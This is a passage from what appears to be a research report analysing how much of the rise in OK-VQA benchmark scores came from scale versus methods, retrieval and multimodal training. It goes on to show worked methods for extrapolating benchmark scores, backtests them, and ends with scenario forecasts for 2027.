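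| KAT, single model | Without GPT-3 (%) | With GPT-3 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Without Wikidata | 18.6 | 49.7 |
| With Wikidata | 44.3 | 53.1 |

GPT-3 raises the score by about 31 points when it is added first and by 8.8 when the system already uses Wikidata. Wikidata adds 25.7 points on its own and 3.4 on top of GPT-3. The order matters so much partly because T5 does not take the image as input. Both sources provide information about what the image contains as well as outside facts, so the gain from whichever is added first includes the benefit of both kinds of information. The 8.8 points are the better estimate of what GPT-3 added to a system that already had some access to the image and to outside knowledge.

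Increasing T5 from 220 million to 770 million parameters also raised the score, from 40.9% to 44.3% with Wikidata alone and from 47.6% to 49.7% with GPT-3 alone. Those gains amount to 6.1 and 3.9 points per tenfold increase in size. The first is close to Flamingo's rate without solved examples.

The two sources helped with different subjects. Wikidata alone beat GPT-3 alone on weather and on brands, while GPT-3 scored 9.3 points higher on plants and animals. Using both helped most with geography, history, language and culture, where the combination scored 10.2 points above the better single source. This fits the view that gains depend on coverage, since adding a source with different facts helped without changing the model's size.

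*REVIVE* (Lin, Xie and colleagues, 2022) kept KAT's main components and made better use of the image. It used an object detector to cut out individual objects, searched Wikidata with each one, and gave T5 visual features of the objects as well as text. Three trained copies voted on the answer and scored 58.0%. The paper's component tests account for the ten-point difference between PICa and REVIVE.

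| Change from PICa to REVIVE | Gain (points) |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned T5 reads GPT-3's answers and reasons | 3.2 |
| More detailed text about the image and its objects | 2.4 |
| Wikidata entries | 1.6 |
| Visual features of the objects | 1.4 |
| Voting among three copies | 1.4 |

The first gain comes from comparing results in two papers, so it may include the effects of other small differences between them. Wikidata adds less than half as much here as in KAT, perhaps because GPT-3 already had better descriptions of the objects when Lin and colleagues added Wikidata.

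*PromptCap* (Hu, Hua and colleagues, 2022) went back to PICa's simpler design but wrote a different caption for each question. If someone asks what time of day it is, the caption should mention the evening light, which an ordinary caption often leaves out. PromptCap trained a captioning model with 470 million parameters to do this and scored 60.4%. With an ordinary captioner that had the same architecture and training data, it scored 56.6%.

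That 56.6% is surprisingly high. PICa had reached only 53.3% even with five human captions per image, so better captions can hardly explain the difference. Hu and colleagues used 32 examples instead of 16, but PICa had gained only 1.2 points when its examples doubled from 8 to 16. They also used a different version of GPT-3, code-davinci-002, with the same 175 billion parameters. Much of the unexplained gain probably came from that version's different training, which a plot of accuracy against parameter count would not show.

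Yu, Ouyang and colleagues (2023) combined prompting with fine-tuning in *Prophet*. They argue that a general caption such as "a group of people walk in a city square" is useless to a model asked to name the fruit on the trees. They trained a VQA model on the benchmark without outside knowledge, then gave GPT-3 that model's most likely answers with their confidence scores, along with solved examples that the VQA model represented similarly to the test question. The system reached 61.1% on the OK-VQA leaderboard.

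From PICa to Prophet, the score rose by 13.1 points with no increase in the size of the main language model. At the rates measured for Flamingo, a model would have to be 20 to 100 times larger to get the same gain from size. Some of the 13.1 points may come from newer versions of GPT-3, but REVIVE's ten-point gain comes mostly from changes that Lin and colleagues tested directly. Better methods can therefore produce a rise as large as the one PICa produced.

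### Text and image data in Flamingo

Results from the systems built on GPT-3 can't be used to separate the effects of text training from those of image training, because GPT-3 never received images. Alayrac and colleagues separated these effects in their 3-billion-parameter Flamingo by changing one part of the training at a time. They gave each version a shorter training run than the final model and tested it with four solved examples. Questions in VQA-v2 are mostly about what the image shows, so comparing results with that benchmark helps identify drops in performance that are specific to outside knowledge.

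| Change to the 3-billion-parameter Flamingo | OK-VQA (%) | VQA-v2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.1 | 55.8 |
| Pretrained language model also trained, not frozen | 33.7 | 47.4 |
| Language model trained from scratch | 31.5 | 45.6 |
| Language model pretrained on C4 | 34.4 | 47.1 |
| No web pages with images among the text | 36.5 | 52.7 |
| No captioned images | 39.2 | 51.6 |
| No captioned videos | 43.0 | 53.9 |
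| Smaller vision encoder | 40.5 | 52.8 |

Each score comes from 1,024 questions taken out of the benchmark's training set, so its sampling error is about 1.5 points. The smaller differences could be due to chance, but the larger ones are too big for that.

Training the language model from scratch lowered the score by 10.6 points. Starting from the pretrained model and updating its weights lowered it by 8.4 points, which Alayrac and colleagues attribute to forgetting. When they kept the original text in the training mix, the pretrained model scored 42.5% and one that started from scratch scored 29.9%, so pretraining on text added about 12.6 points when forgetting was not a problem.

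Frozen had the same problem. Its accuracy with four examples fell from 12.6% to 4.6% when Tsimpoukelli and colleagues also trained its language model. The 12-billion-parameter version of PaLM-E did better with its language model unfrozen, but its training mix included OK-VQA questions, so it could have improved on the benchmark while forgetting other things.

The quality of the training text mattered even at a fixed model size. Replacing DeepMind's text collection with C4, which is smaller and less filtered, lowered the score by 7.7 points. Frozen's language model was also trained on C4, which may be another reason for its low score.

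Missing facts probably explain only part of the lower OK-VQA scores, because VQA-v2 scores fell by 8.7 points after the same change. Poorer text training may also make a model worse at following solved examples or understanding questions. The drop in OK-VQA scores therefore measures the general value of a good language model, including its stored knowledge.

Among the multimodal data, removing the web pages lowered scores the most, by 5.6 points on OK-VQA and 3.1 on VQA-v2. The pages may have taught the model facts about things in the pictures. They may also have helped it use prompts with solved examples, because they were the only training data in which several images and passages of text followed one another. Testing the same models without solved examples would help distinguish these explanations.

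Going from the 3-billion to the 9-billion-parameter Flamingo added 6.0 points with four examples. Removing the web pages lowered the score by about the same amount, and using the poorer text collection lowered it by more. Both changes were tested on a small model, and the largest Flamingo might have been less sensitive to them.

### Smaller models that caught up

If scale meant only parameter count, a later model that matched a much larger earlier one would show how much the other improvements contributed. The comparison is fair only if both models were given the same kind of test.

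BLIP-2 is sometimes a poor example of a small model catching up. Hu and colleagues list it at 45.9% without solved examples, using a language model with 11 billion parameters. That is 40 points above Frozen, whose language model was only slightly smaller, so better image training and a language model tuned to follow instructions made a huge difference. But it is no better than Flamingo for its size. A line through the two larger Flamingo models, plotted by the size of their language models, also gives 45.9% at 11 billion. (Flamingo's prompt contained two questions and answers without images, which may have helped it a little.)

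The 3-billion-parameter version of PaliGemma 2 nearly matched the 17-billion-parameter PaLI after the same kind of fine-tuning. At PaliGemma 2's rate of improvement with size, a 17-billion version would have scored 69.7%, about 5 points more than PaLI. The improvement at a fixed size was therefore about 2.3 points a year. The 10-billion version also beat the 55-billion-parameter PaLI-X, by 68.0% to 66.1%.

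A more dramatic case is Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model from 2025 with a reported score of 72.4%. PICa scored 48.0% using GPT-3, a language model 25 times larger. The settings differ, and the newer score may reflect more generous marking. Qwen2.5's language models were trained on 18 trillion tokens, which takes about 7.6 × 10²³ operations for a model with 7 billion parameters. Training GPT-3 took roughly 3 × 10²³. The smaller model used more than twice as much compute, even before any training on images, so its lead could still be due to scale, which parameter count measures poorly here.

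### Search against stored knowledge

Retrieval systems were another alternative to large language models. TRiG, which searches Wikipedia, scored 50.5% according to Hu and colleagues, higher than PICa and nearly the same as the largest Flamingo without solved examples. But TRiG was trained on OK-VQA, unlike the other two. With 32 solved examples, Flamingo scored 7 points higher than TRiG.

PaLI is a fairer comparison with retrieval systems because it was also fine-tuned. Without retrieval, it scored 14 points more than TRiG and 6.5 more than REVIVE. With good multimodal training and only a tenth of GPT-3's parameters, it had overtaken systems that combined retrieval with GPT-3.

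Once a system could read the image and answer well, search has usually added only a few points to its OK-VQA score. It added 1.4 points for the best model in 2019 and 3.4 for KAT with GPT-3. Search seems to matter far more for rare entities, based on Wiki-PRF's results on InfoSeek.

### A rough division of the rise

The record rose 39.0 points between June 2019 and December 2023, from 27.8% to 66.8%. The first 11.6 points came before PICa. Yang and colleagues list ViLBERT, a model pretrained on captioned images, at 35.2% without a knowledge source. Multimodal training can therefore account for at least 7.4 of those 11.6 points, and better use of retrieved knowledge can account for most of the rest.

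The next 8.6 points came with PICa, which used GPT-3, and the ten after that came from new methods that used the same model. PaLI then added 6.5 points with a model smaller than GPT-3. Of the last 2.3 points, at most 1.6 came from a larger model, since PaLI-X scored 1.6 points higher than PaLI. The other 0.7 came from further training of PaLI-X.

The table combines these steps with the component tests. The ranges are rough judgements, and a higher value in one row means a lower value in another.

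| Source of the gain | Points out of 39 | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Larger or better-trained language model | 4–10 | 2.6 to 8.6 points of PICa's step, and PaLI-X's lead over PaLI |
| Multimodal training and better image features | 11–17 | ViLBERT, REVIVE's visual features, and much of PaLI's step |
| Prompting and image descriptions | 2–8 | Up to 6.0 points of PICa's step, and REVIVE's text about the image |
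| Retrieval | 4–8 | Systems before PICa, then KAT and REVIVE |
| Fine-tuning and voting | 3–9 | REVIVE, and possibly part of PaLI's step |

The ranges are widest where the published tests cannot separate one effect from another. PICa's gain came from combining a large language model with prompting that may work well only in such a model. GPT-3 differed from earlier language models in size and training text, and nobody ran PICa with a smaller GPT-3. PaLI's developers could fine-tune the whole model, whereas those who used GPT-3 could train only the parts around it. PaLM-E's smallest version gained 4.6 points from fine-tuning, so fine-tuning may account for up to 4.6 points of PaLI's 6.5-point lead.

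The share due to scale also depends on what counts as scale. A larger or better-trained language model explains perhaps a tenth to a quarter of the rise. Counting multimodal training as well brings the share to between 40% and 70%, but some of that came from better data and designs rather than more data. In the fastest year, from just before PICa to PaLI, the record rose by 25.1 points, and the move to GPT-3 explains at most about a third of that. That year is therefore weak evidence that scale alone can make scores jump.

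## How to extrapolate scores to a given year

Larger models explain only part of the past rise in scores, so a forecast for a given year also has to allow for better methods, better data and flaws in the benchmark. A forecaster can do this in six steps.

1. Fix the benchmark, the metric and the setting. The best-supported OK-VQA record is 71.2% under the official soft accuracy. It is 77.8% if any published "accuracy" counts, and 86.8% if a language model may mark answers by how close they are in meaning. "When will a model reach 75%?" therefore has several answers. The forecaster should also decide what happens if nobody publishes a new score.
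2. Choose record scores or one model family. Records suit a question about the best system in the world, but they mix many training recipes. A single family shows the effect of scale more cleanly, but the forecaster then has to guess whether its developer will release a larger version in time.
3. Choose a curve. A straight line will do for a short period in the middle of the score range. Near the floor or the ceiling, an S-shaped logistic curve is safer because it flattens at both ends.
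4. Set the floor and the ceiling. The floor is the score from guessing, which is close to zero for OK-VQA and 23.9% for MMMU. The ceiling depends on how many reference answers are wrong. The share of questions that at least one model has ever answered correctly is a useful check. For SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, Epoch AI, a research institute, found that this share was 87%.
5. Translate scale into years, if the horizontal axis is compute or model size.
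6. Attach a range, preferably from the errors that the same method made on past data. A record cannot fall, so the current record is the lower limit.

With floor *g*, ceiling *K* and time *t*, the logistic curve is

$$\text{score}(t) = g + \frac{K-g}{1+e^{-(a+bt)}}$$

where *a* sets the starting level and *b* the speed of the rise.

The exact shape of the fitted curve usually matters less than its ceiling. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, once with an S-shaped curve and once with a straight line cut off at 0 and 100%. In cross-validation, which tests a fit on data left out of it, the mean squared error was 0.0098 for the S-shaped curve and 0.0095 for the straight line. Both correspond to a typical error of about 10 percentage points, so there is little reason to prefer either shape based on these data.

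### A test on past data

Suppose a forecaster in September 2022 wants to predict the OK-VQA record for December 2023 from only two scores, 27.8% in June 2019 and 64.5% in September 2022. The scores are 39 months apart, and the target date is 15 months after the second.

A straight line rises by 36.7 / 39 = 0.94 points a month. Fifteen more months add 14.1 points, which gives 78.6%.

For a logistic curve with a floor of zero, the quantity that rises evenly is ln(*s* / (*K* − *s*)), where *s* is the score. With a ceiling of 100, it was ln(27.8 / 72.2) = −0.95 in 2019 and ln(64.5 / 35.5) = 0.60 in 2022, a rise of 1.55. Fifteen more months add 1.55 × 15 / 39 = 0.60 and bring it to 1.19. Converting back to a score gives

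$$\frac{100}{1+e^{-1.19}} = 76.7$$

With a ceiling of 75, the two starting values are ln(27.8 / 47.2) = −0.53 and ln(64.5 / 10.5) = 1.82. The same steps give 2.72, so the extrapolated score is 75 / (1 + e^−2.72) = 70.4.

The table compares these forecasts with the actual records and extends the forecasts to December 2024. The last row shows the forecast if the record doesn't change.

| Method | December 2023 (%) | Error (points) | December 2024 (%) | Error (points) |
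|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 78.6 | +11.8 | 89.9 | +18.7 |
| Logistic, ceiling 100 | 76.7 | +9.9 | 84.2 | +13.0 |
| Logistic, ceiling 75 | 70.4 | +3.6 | 72.7 | +1.5 |
| No change | 64.5 | −2.3 | 64.5 | −6.7 |
| Actual record | 66.8 | – | 71.2 | – |

All three curves were too high for December 2023, and assuming no change was more accurate. Replacing the straight line with a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100 reduced the error for that date by only 2 points, while lowering the ceiling to 75 reduced it by another 6. For December 2024, the curve with a ceiling of 75 was the most accurate.

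However, choosing a ceiling of 75 relies on hindsight, because nothing in the two scores supports it. Two of the ceilings calculated earlier from the flaws in OK-VQA's reference answers, 72.8 and 89.4, give forecasts of 69.4% and 74.7% for December 2023. The actual record was 66.8%. Matching it requires a ceiling of about 67.8, which PaliGemma 2 passed a year later. A forecaster who had fitted the ceiling to the slow period would have wrongly concluded that progress was almost over.

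Two scores also give no estimate of error. A logistic curve with a fixed ceiling has two free parameters, like a straight line, so it passes exactly through any two scores. That leaves no scatter from which to judge how far off the next prediction might be.

The scores in between show how uncertain the forecast was. It depended more on the choice of period than on the choice of curve. Until the summer of 2021 the record rose by about 5 points a year, and in the following year or so it rose by 25.1 points. Continuing the slower rate from September 2022 gives about 71% for December 2023, and continuing the faster rate gives about 96%.

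A straight-line forecast from an earlier starting date would have been too low instead. In the summer of 2021 the record was 39.4%, so adding 5 points a year would have given about 45% for September 2022. The actual record was 19 points higher. The forecast from the later starting date, which also covered little more than a year, was 12 points too high. Two errors are too few to establish a proper range, but they suggest that ±5 points would have been far too narrow while the record was in the middle of the scale.

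### From compute to years

The other main route starts from the effect of scale and then asks how fast scale will grow. The basic formula is

$$\text{points per year} = \text{points per tenfold of compute} \times \log_{10}(\text{yearly growth factor})$$

If training compute grows fivefold a year, it rises by log₁₀(5), or about 0.70 orders of magnitude, each year. At threefold growth, it would rise by about 0.48.

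Flamingo gives a rough value for the points per tenfold. Its score without solved examples rose by 5.9 points when the language model grew from 7 to 70 billion parameters. Wei and colleagues report that the larger of two Chinchilla models of these sizes took 66 times as much compute to train. If they are the same models that Flamingo used, the 5.9 points came from 1.82 tenfold increases, or 3.24 points each. At fivefold growth, that makes 2.3 points a year. With four solved examples the gain was 8.1 points, which works out at 3.1 points a year. (This ignores the compute for the image training.)

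A common mistake is to multiply the gain per tenfold increase in parameters by the growth in compute. For the same pair of models, this gives 5.9 × 0.7 = 4.1 points a year, almost twice the correct figure. The estimate is too high because developers usually increase training tokens along with parameters, so compute grows faster than model size.

Data from *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) show how badly parameter counts can mislead. The last column gives scores on MMLU, a text exam benchmark.

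| Language model | Parameters | Training tokens | Compute (10²¹ operations) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | 176 billion | 0.37 trillion | 387 | 30.9 |
| Llama 2 7B | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 84 | 43.8 |
| Llama 2 70B | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 840 | 69.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 720 | 66.5 |

Llama 3 8B has about a ninth of the parameters of Llama 2 70B, but it took nearly as much compute to train and scored nearly as well. BLOOM is the largest of the four models and has the lowest score. Compute is a better guide to scores than size, but an imperfect one, since BLOOM scored lower than Llama 2 7B despite taking more compute to train.

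Better algorithms and data account for much of the rest. They shift the whole curve, so that the same compute produces a higher score. Ho and colleagues estimate the size of this shift with the equation

$$C = k \ln F + b$$

in which *C* is a model's general capability on a scale they derive from many benchmarks, *F* is its training compute, *k* is the gain from more compute and *b* is the quality of the training method. They estimated *k* within three families of Llama models, each with a single training recipe, and got an average of 0.168. Among leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6, each year.

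That figure is very uncertain. The three families gave central estimates of 4, 5 and 20, and the full range is 1 (no improvement) to 50. Ho and colleagues trust the highest estimate least, because they cannot explain why compute seems to help the Llama 3.1 models so little. They also assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, but had too little data to test this.

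Their numbers provide a check on the assumption that compute grows fivefold a year. Capability at the frontier rose by about 0.55 units a year. Subtracting the 0.297 that came from better methods leaves 0.253, which corresponds to compute growth of e^(0.253 / 0.168), or 4.5 times a year.

A forecaster can combine the two kinds of growth by multiplying them. The table does this for Flamingo's 3.24 points per tenfold increase.

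| Yearly gain from better methods | Combined growth per year | Tenfolds per year | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 times | 0.70 | 2.3 |
| 6 times | 30 times | 1.48 | 4.8 |
| 50 times | 250 times | 2.40 | 7.8 |

Starting from 64.5% in September 2022, the first two rows give predictions of 69.6% and 75.3% for December 2024. The actual record, 71.2%, lies between them. This method did better than the straight line, but it had the benefit of hindsight, since the efficiency estimates date from 2025. It also applies a rate from models not trained on the benchmark to a record set by fine-tuned models.

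The middle row implies that better methods add about 2.5 points a year. PaliGemma 2 improved on PaLI by about 2.3 points a year at the same size. The two figures are close partly by luck, because a newer model of the same size has usually also trained on more data.

This method also requires the growth rate for the models that will be tested on OK-VQA. The largest AI models may use five times more compute each year, but the OK-VQA record went from PaLM-E, with 562 billion parameters, to PaliGemma 2, with 28 billion. If developers of the largest models don't publish OK-VQA scores, the growth of those models has little effect on the record.

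### Predicting one benchmark from others

A forecaster who lacks a long series of scores on one benchmark can use data from other benchmarks. David Owen's 2024 paper *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* is an early study of the simplest approach, which predicts scores on text benchmarks from training compute alone. According to Ho and colleagues, Owen found that scores were moderately predictable this way, but that forecasting is especially hard before scores reach the steep part of a benchmark's S-curve.

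Ruan and colleagues improved on this by using compute to predict other benchmark scores, and those scores to predict the target score. Across 77 public language models from 21 families, three underlying numbers captured about 97% of the variation in scores on standard text benchmarks, and the first alone captured nearly 80%. Within a family, these numbers rose linearly with the logarithm of compute. The families differed mainly in how much capability they got from a given amount of compute.

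The method then links the three capability numbers to the target score through an S-shaped curve,

$$\ln\frac{\text{score}}{1-\text{score}} = \beta_1 S_1 + \beta_2 S_2 + \beta_3 S_3 + \alpha$$

where the *S* values describe the model, and α and the β values are constants fitted for each target benchmark. A researcher can include models whose training compute is secret, because the formula needs only their benchmark scores.

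Ruan and colleagues tested the method on tasks that Wei and colleagues had listed as emergent. They usually fitted the curve to the 47 models that had used no more compute than Llama 2 7B, then predicted the scores of the 30 larger ones. For arithmetic they lowered the limit to a quarter of that compute, because otherwise too many of the fitted models could already do the task. The predictions were close and clearly better than those based on compute, while those based on model size were the worst. Ruan and colleagues also published their formulas and checked them four months later on 20 newer models, including the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and the predictions were reasonably accurate.

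Their formula for a task that involves unscrambling words shows why a smooth curve can still surprise a forecaster. Expressed in terms of Llama 2's compute in units of 10²¹ operations, it is

$$\ln\frac{\text{score}}{1-\text{score}} = 2.00 \log_{10} C - 6.11$$

For *C* of 8.4, 84, 840 and 8,400, the scores are 1.4%, 9.4%, 43.5% and 85.0%. With *C* on a log scale, a straight line through the first two scores would predict 17.5% for the third. The rise is sudden by the definition used for the steady and sudden views, but anyone who knows the right curve can predict it.

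The forecast for a task in phonetic spelling, however, only roughly followed the real trend, and the one for math word problems answered without written reasoning was somewhat off for the newer models. Ruan and colleagues also found that extrapolating from compute within a single family usually takes at least five models. Even then, the Qwen1.5 and OPT families each gave an accurate forecast on one task and a poor one on another. Flamingo and PaliGemma 2 have only three sizes each, so forecasts based on either should have a wide range.

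Applying the method to OK-VQA would require running only a dozen or so multimodal models on it under the same rules, and running their language backbones on the standard text tests. In one test of the method, 12 well-chosen models worked about as well as all 47. Li and colleagues' law for average multimodal accuracy was off by less than 2 points for two 72-billion-parameter models, which suggests that the link from text scores to image scores is strong enough to be useful. Neither method gives a date by itself, because the forecaster still has to predict the text scores of future models.

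Ho and colleagues' method does include a link to dates. They give each model a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope α, and assume that

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha(C-D)}}$$

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50% on it. Because some models were tested on more than one benchmark, the fit can place easy old benchmarks and hard new ones on the same scale. The best models improved by 0.55 units a year on that scale (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). GPT-4 was at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65.

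For a hypothetical image benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 2, GPT-5 would score 78.6%. A year of progress at the average rate would raise the best score to 91.7%, and rates at the ends of its confidence interval would raise it to 90.0% and 93.3%. Over one year, uncertainty about the rate therefore changes the result by less than 2 points either way, much less than the typical error of about 10 points in fitting a single score.

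That error may be larger for questions about images. GeoBench, which tests whether a model can tell where a photograph was taken, was among the benchmarks the method fitted worst. Google's Gemini models did better on it than their general capability implied, and several of Anthropic's Claude models did worse. A single capability number cannot show that one developer has put more work into images than another. The 38 benchmarks do not include OK-VQA, A-OKVQA, VCR or MMMU.

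New benchmarks cause a different problem. When nearly all models score close to zero, the scores provide little information about the slope, and the fit tends to overestimate the difficulty. A forecast for a new test of rare facts would then probably be too low. Ho and colleagues say it may be better to extrapolate a single benchmark's own scores when the capability number describes that benchmark poorly.

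They also tested their forecast of general capability on past data. A straight line fitted to models released before September 2024 slightly underestimated capability over the following year, because developers had begun to release models trained to reason at length before answering. Capability rose by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and by 0.69 units a year afterwards. A forecaster can use the average of the two rates or only the recent one, and over three years the two forecasts differ by several tenths of a unit.

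### How accurate human forecasts have been

Forecasters have underestimated progress on AI benchmarks more often than they have overestimated it. There appears to be no public forecasting question on OK-VQA, A-OKVQA, VCR or MMMU, so this evidence comes from other benchmarks.

The largest set of questions about image benchmarks comes from a tournament on Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, commissioned the forecasts in 2019. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analysed the 69 of 111 questions that had clear answers by June 2023. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated the growth of computing power and the number of new papers. These errors cancelled out across all the questions, leaving no overall bias.

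Tournament forecasters predicted the best score in January 2022 for detecting objects in COCO, which also supplied OK-VQA's photographs. About a year before that date, their median forecast was 58.9, and the middle half of the forecast distribution ran from 57.6 to 62.1. The result was higher, at 63.3. On SQuAD 2.0, a text reading test, the forecast was too high. The record was 90.94% on all three dates that the tournament covered, from June 2021 to February 2023, but the median forecast for the last date was 91.85%. That test was close to saturation, as OK-VQA may be.

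The combined forecasts were only a little better than chance. Prieto used a logarithmic score, which is higher when a forecaster gave a higher probability to what happened, and zero when they treated every value in the allowed range as equally likely. The average was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all numerical questions on Metaculus, and about 30% of the forecasts scored below zero. Forecasting two years ahead was no harder than forecasting less than a year ahead. When forecasts were too optimistic, the result was more likely to fall in the lowest tenth of the predicted distribution than between that tenth and the median, which suggests that the ranges were too narrow.

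Forecasts for 2025 were more accurate. Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people predicted the best scores on five benchmarks at the end of that year. Most of the forecasters had only a few years' experience in AI, and they expected very rapid progress. The table leaves out one test that isn't scored in percentages, for which the forecast was almost exactly right.

| Benchmark | Score at the time (%) | Median forecast (%) | Result (%) |
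|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 55.0 | 88 | 80.9 |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35 | 62 | 82 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5 | 60 | 72.6 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 2.0 | 40 | 40.7 |

The average error was 10 points, and three of the four forecasts were too low. An error of 10 points is fairly good here because the four scores rose by about 40 points on average. The same error would be poor for OK-VQA, where the record has lately risen by about 3 points a year.

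SWE-bench Verified is the most useful case here because its score was already high. Some forecasters predicted values near 90%, reasoning that benchmarks usually saturate quickly once they reach the steep part of the S-curve. The score stopped rising about 9 points below that. Epoch AI doubted that flawed questions were the cause, since other analyses had put the share of errors at 5 to 10%. But an OpenAI audit released in February 2026 found faulty tests in at least 59% of the 138 problems it examined, or about 16% of the whole benchmark, so faulty tests may have held the score down.

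Forecasters who are more cautious about AI have tended to predict too little progress. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that both experts and superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate forecasts, underestimated progress on the text benchmarks MATH, MMLU and QuALITY. They made these predictions in 2022, during the institute's 169-person tournament on long-term risks. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, also from the institute, reports that the two groups were about equally accurate on the 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025, and that expertise in the subject gave no clear advantage.

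Not all forecasts were too low. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, one participant in the survey for 2025 reviewed predictions from December 2024 and found them somewhat too high on benchmarks. The underestimates came mostly from tests with plenty of room for improvement, while forecasts for SQuAD 2.0 and SWE-bench Verified, where scores were already high, were too high. A forecaster should therefore not simply add a few points to every estimate.

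### A forecast for December 2027 under each view

Suppose we want to predict the highest OK-VQA score by December 2027, under the official metric and with training on the benchmark allowed. The record was 71.2% in December 2024, up 6.7 points from 27 months earlier. The table extends this rate by three years.

| Curve | December 2027 (%) |
|---|---|
| Straight line | 80.1 |
| Logistic, ceiling 100 | 78.8 |
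| Logistic, ceiling 89.4 | 77.9 |
| Logistic, ceiling 81.1 | 76.4 |
| Logistic, ceiling 72.8 | 72.6 |

Someone who thinks the gains are steady would probably choose a middle value of about 76% and treat the ceiling as the main uncertainty. For comparison, PaliGemma 2's score at the lower image resolution rose by 7.2 points per tenfold increase in parameters between its two largest versions. If that trend continued, a version with 280 billion parameters would score about 78%. But even if scores rise steadily with size, there might not be anyone who trains such a model and tests it on OK-VQA by the end of 2027.

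If gains are sudden, a forecast has to allow for a jump. The score rose by more than 20 points in one year of the five and a half years of records to December 2024, so a simple base rate is a little under one in five per year. That rate overstates the chance of another such jump now, because the earlier one started from 39.4%, where there was far more room to improve, and came mostly from changes in method. If the ceiling is 81.1%, even a perfect system could gain only about 10 points from 71.2%. A forecaster should therefore limit any jump to the room left below the ceiling rather than assume it will be as large as the last one.

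On the coverage view, models already know most of the facts that OK-VQA tests, so more data of the same kind may add little. The record score could also stall because developers stop reporting results on the benchmark. A rule that someone must run the best available model on it would prevent this. Without that rule, forecasters have to predict whether developers will report scores as well as how well their models will perform.

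A mixture of scenarios is a simple way to include these possibilities. In the example below, a stall leaves the record at 71.2%. Continued progress gives a score around 76%, with a standard deviation of 2 points. A jump gives any score between 79% and 85% with equal probability. The weights are illustrative judgements, and nobody has estimated them from data.

| View | Stall | Continued progress | Jump | Average forecast (%) | Middle 80% of outcomes (%) |
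|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 5% | 90% | 5% | 76.1 | 73–79 |
| Sudden | 25% | 50% | 25% | 76.3 | 71–83 |
| Coverage | 50% | 45% | 5% | 73.9 | 71–78 |

The average for the sudden view, for example, is 0.25 × 71.2 + 0.5 × 76 + 0.25 × 82 = 76.3, almost the same as for the steady view, but the range is twice as wide. The coverage view lowers the average by about 2 points. The averages are close because the record cannot fall and the ceiling is probably not far above it, so a correct forecast for OK-VQA in 2027 would be only weak evidence for any one view.

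The views differ much more on tests of rare entities. The 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model named only 20.5% of the entities in WorldVQA, which leaves plenty of room for a jump. A forecaster who holds the steady view would extend the gain from larger models, while one who holds the coverage view would ask whether developers plan to add labelled photographs of the kinds of things the test covers. Wiki-PRF's search and extra training nearly doubled Qwen2.5-VL-7B's InfoSeek score, so a forecast for that benchmark should also state whether models may look things up. For a benchmark that mixes common and rare subjects, it is safer to forecast each group of questions separately and then average the results, weighted by the number of questions in each group.

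New scores should change the weights, but only gradually. When Ho and colleagues simulated a doubling in the rate of progress, their method usually detected it within two or three months, but when the simulated rate didn't change, the method still raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average. Their simulations had dozens of new models a year, whereas OK-VQA now gets only a few serious results. A single surprising score is therefore weak evidence of a new trend, especially if it was marked under a different rule.
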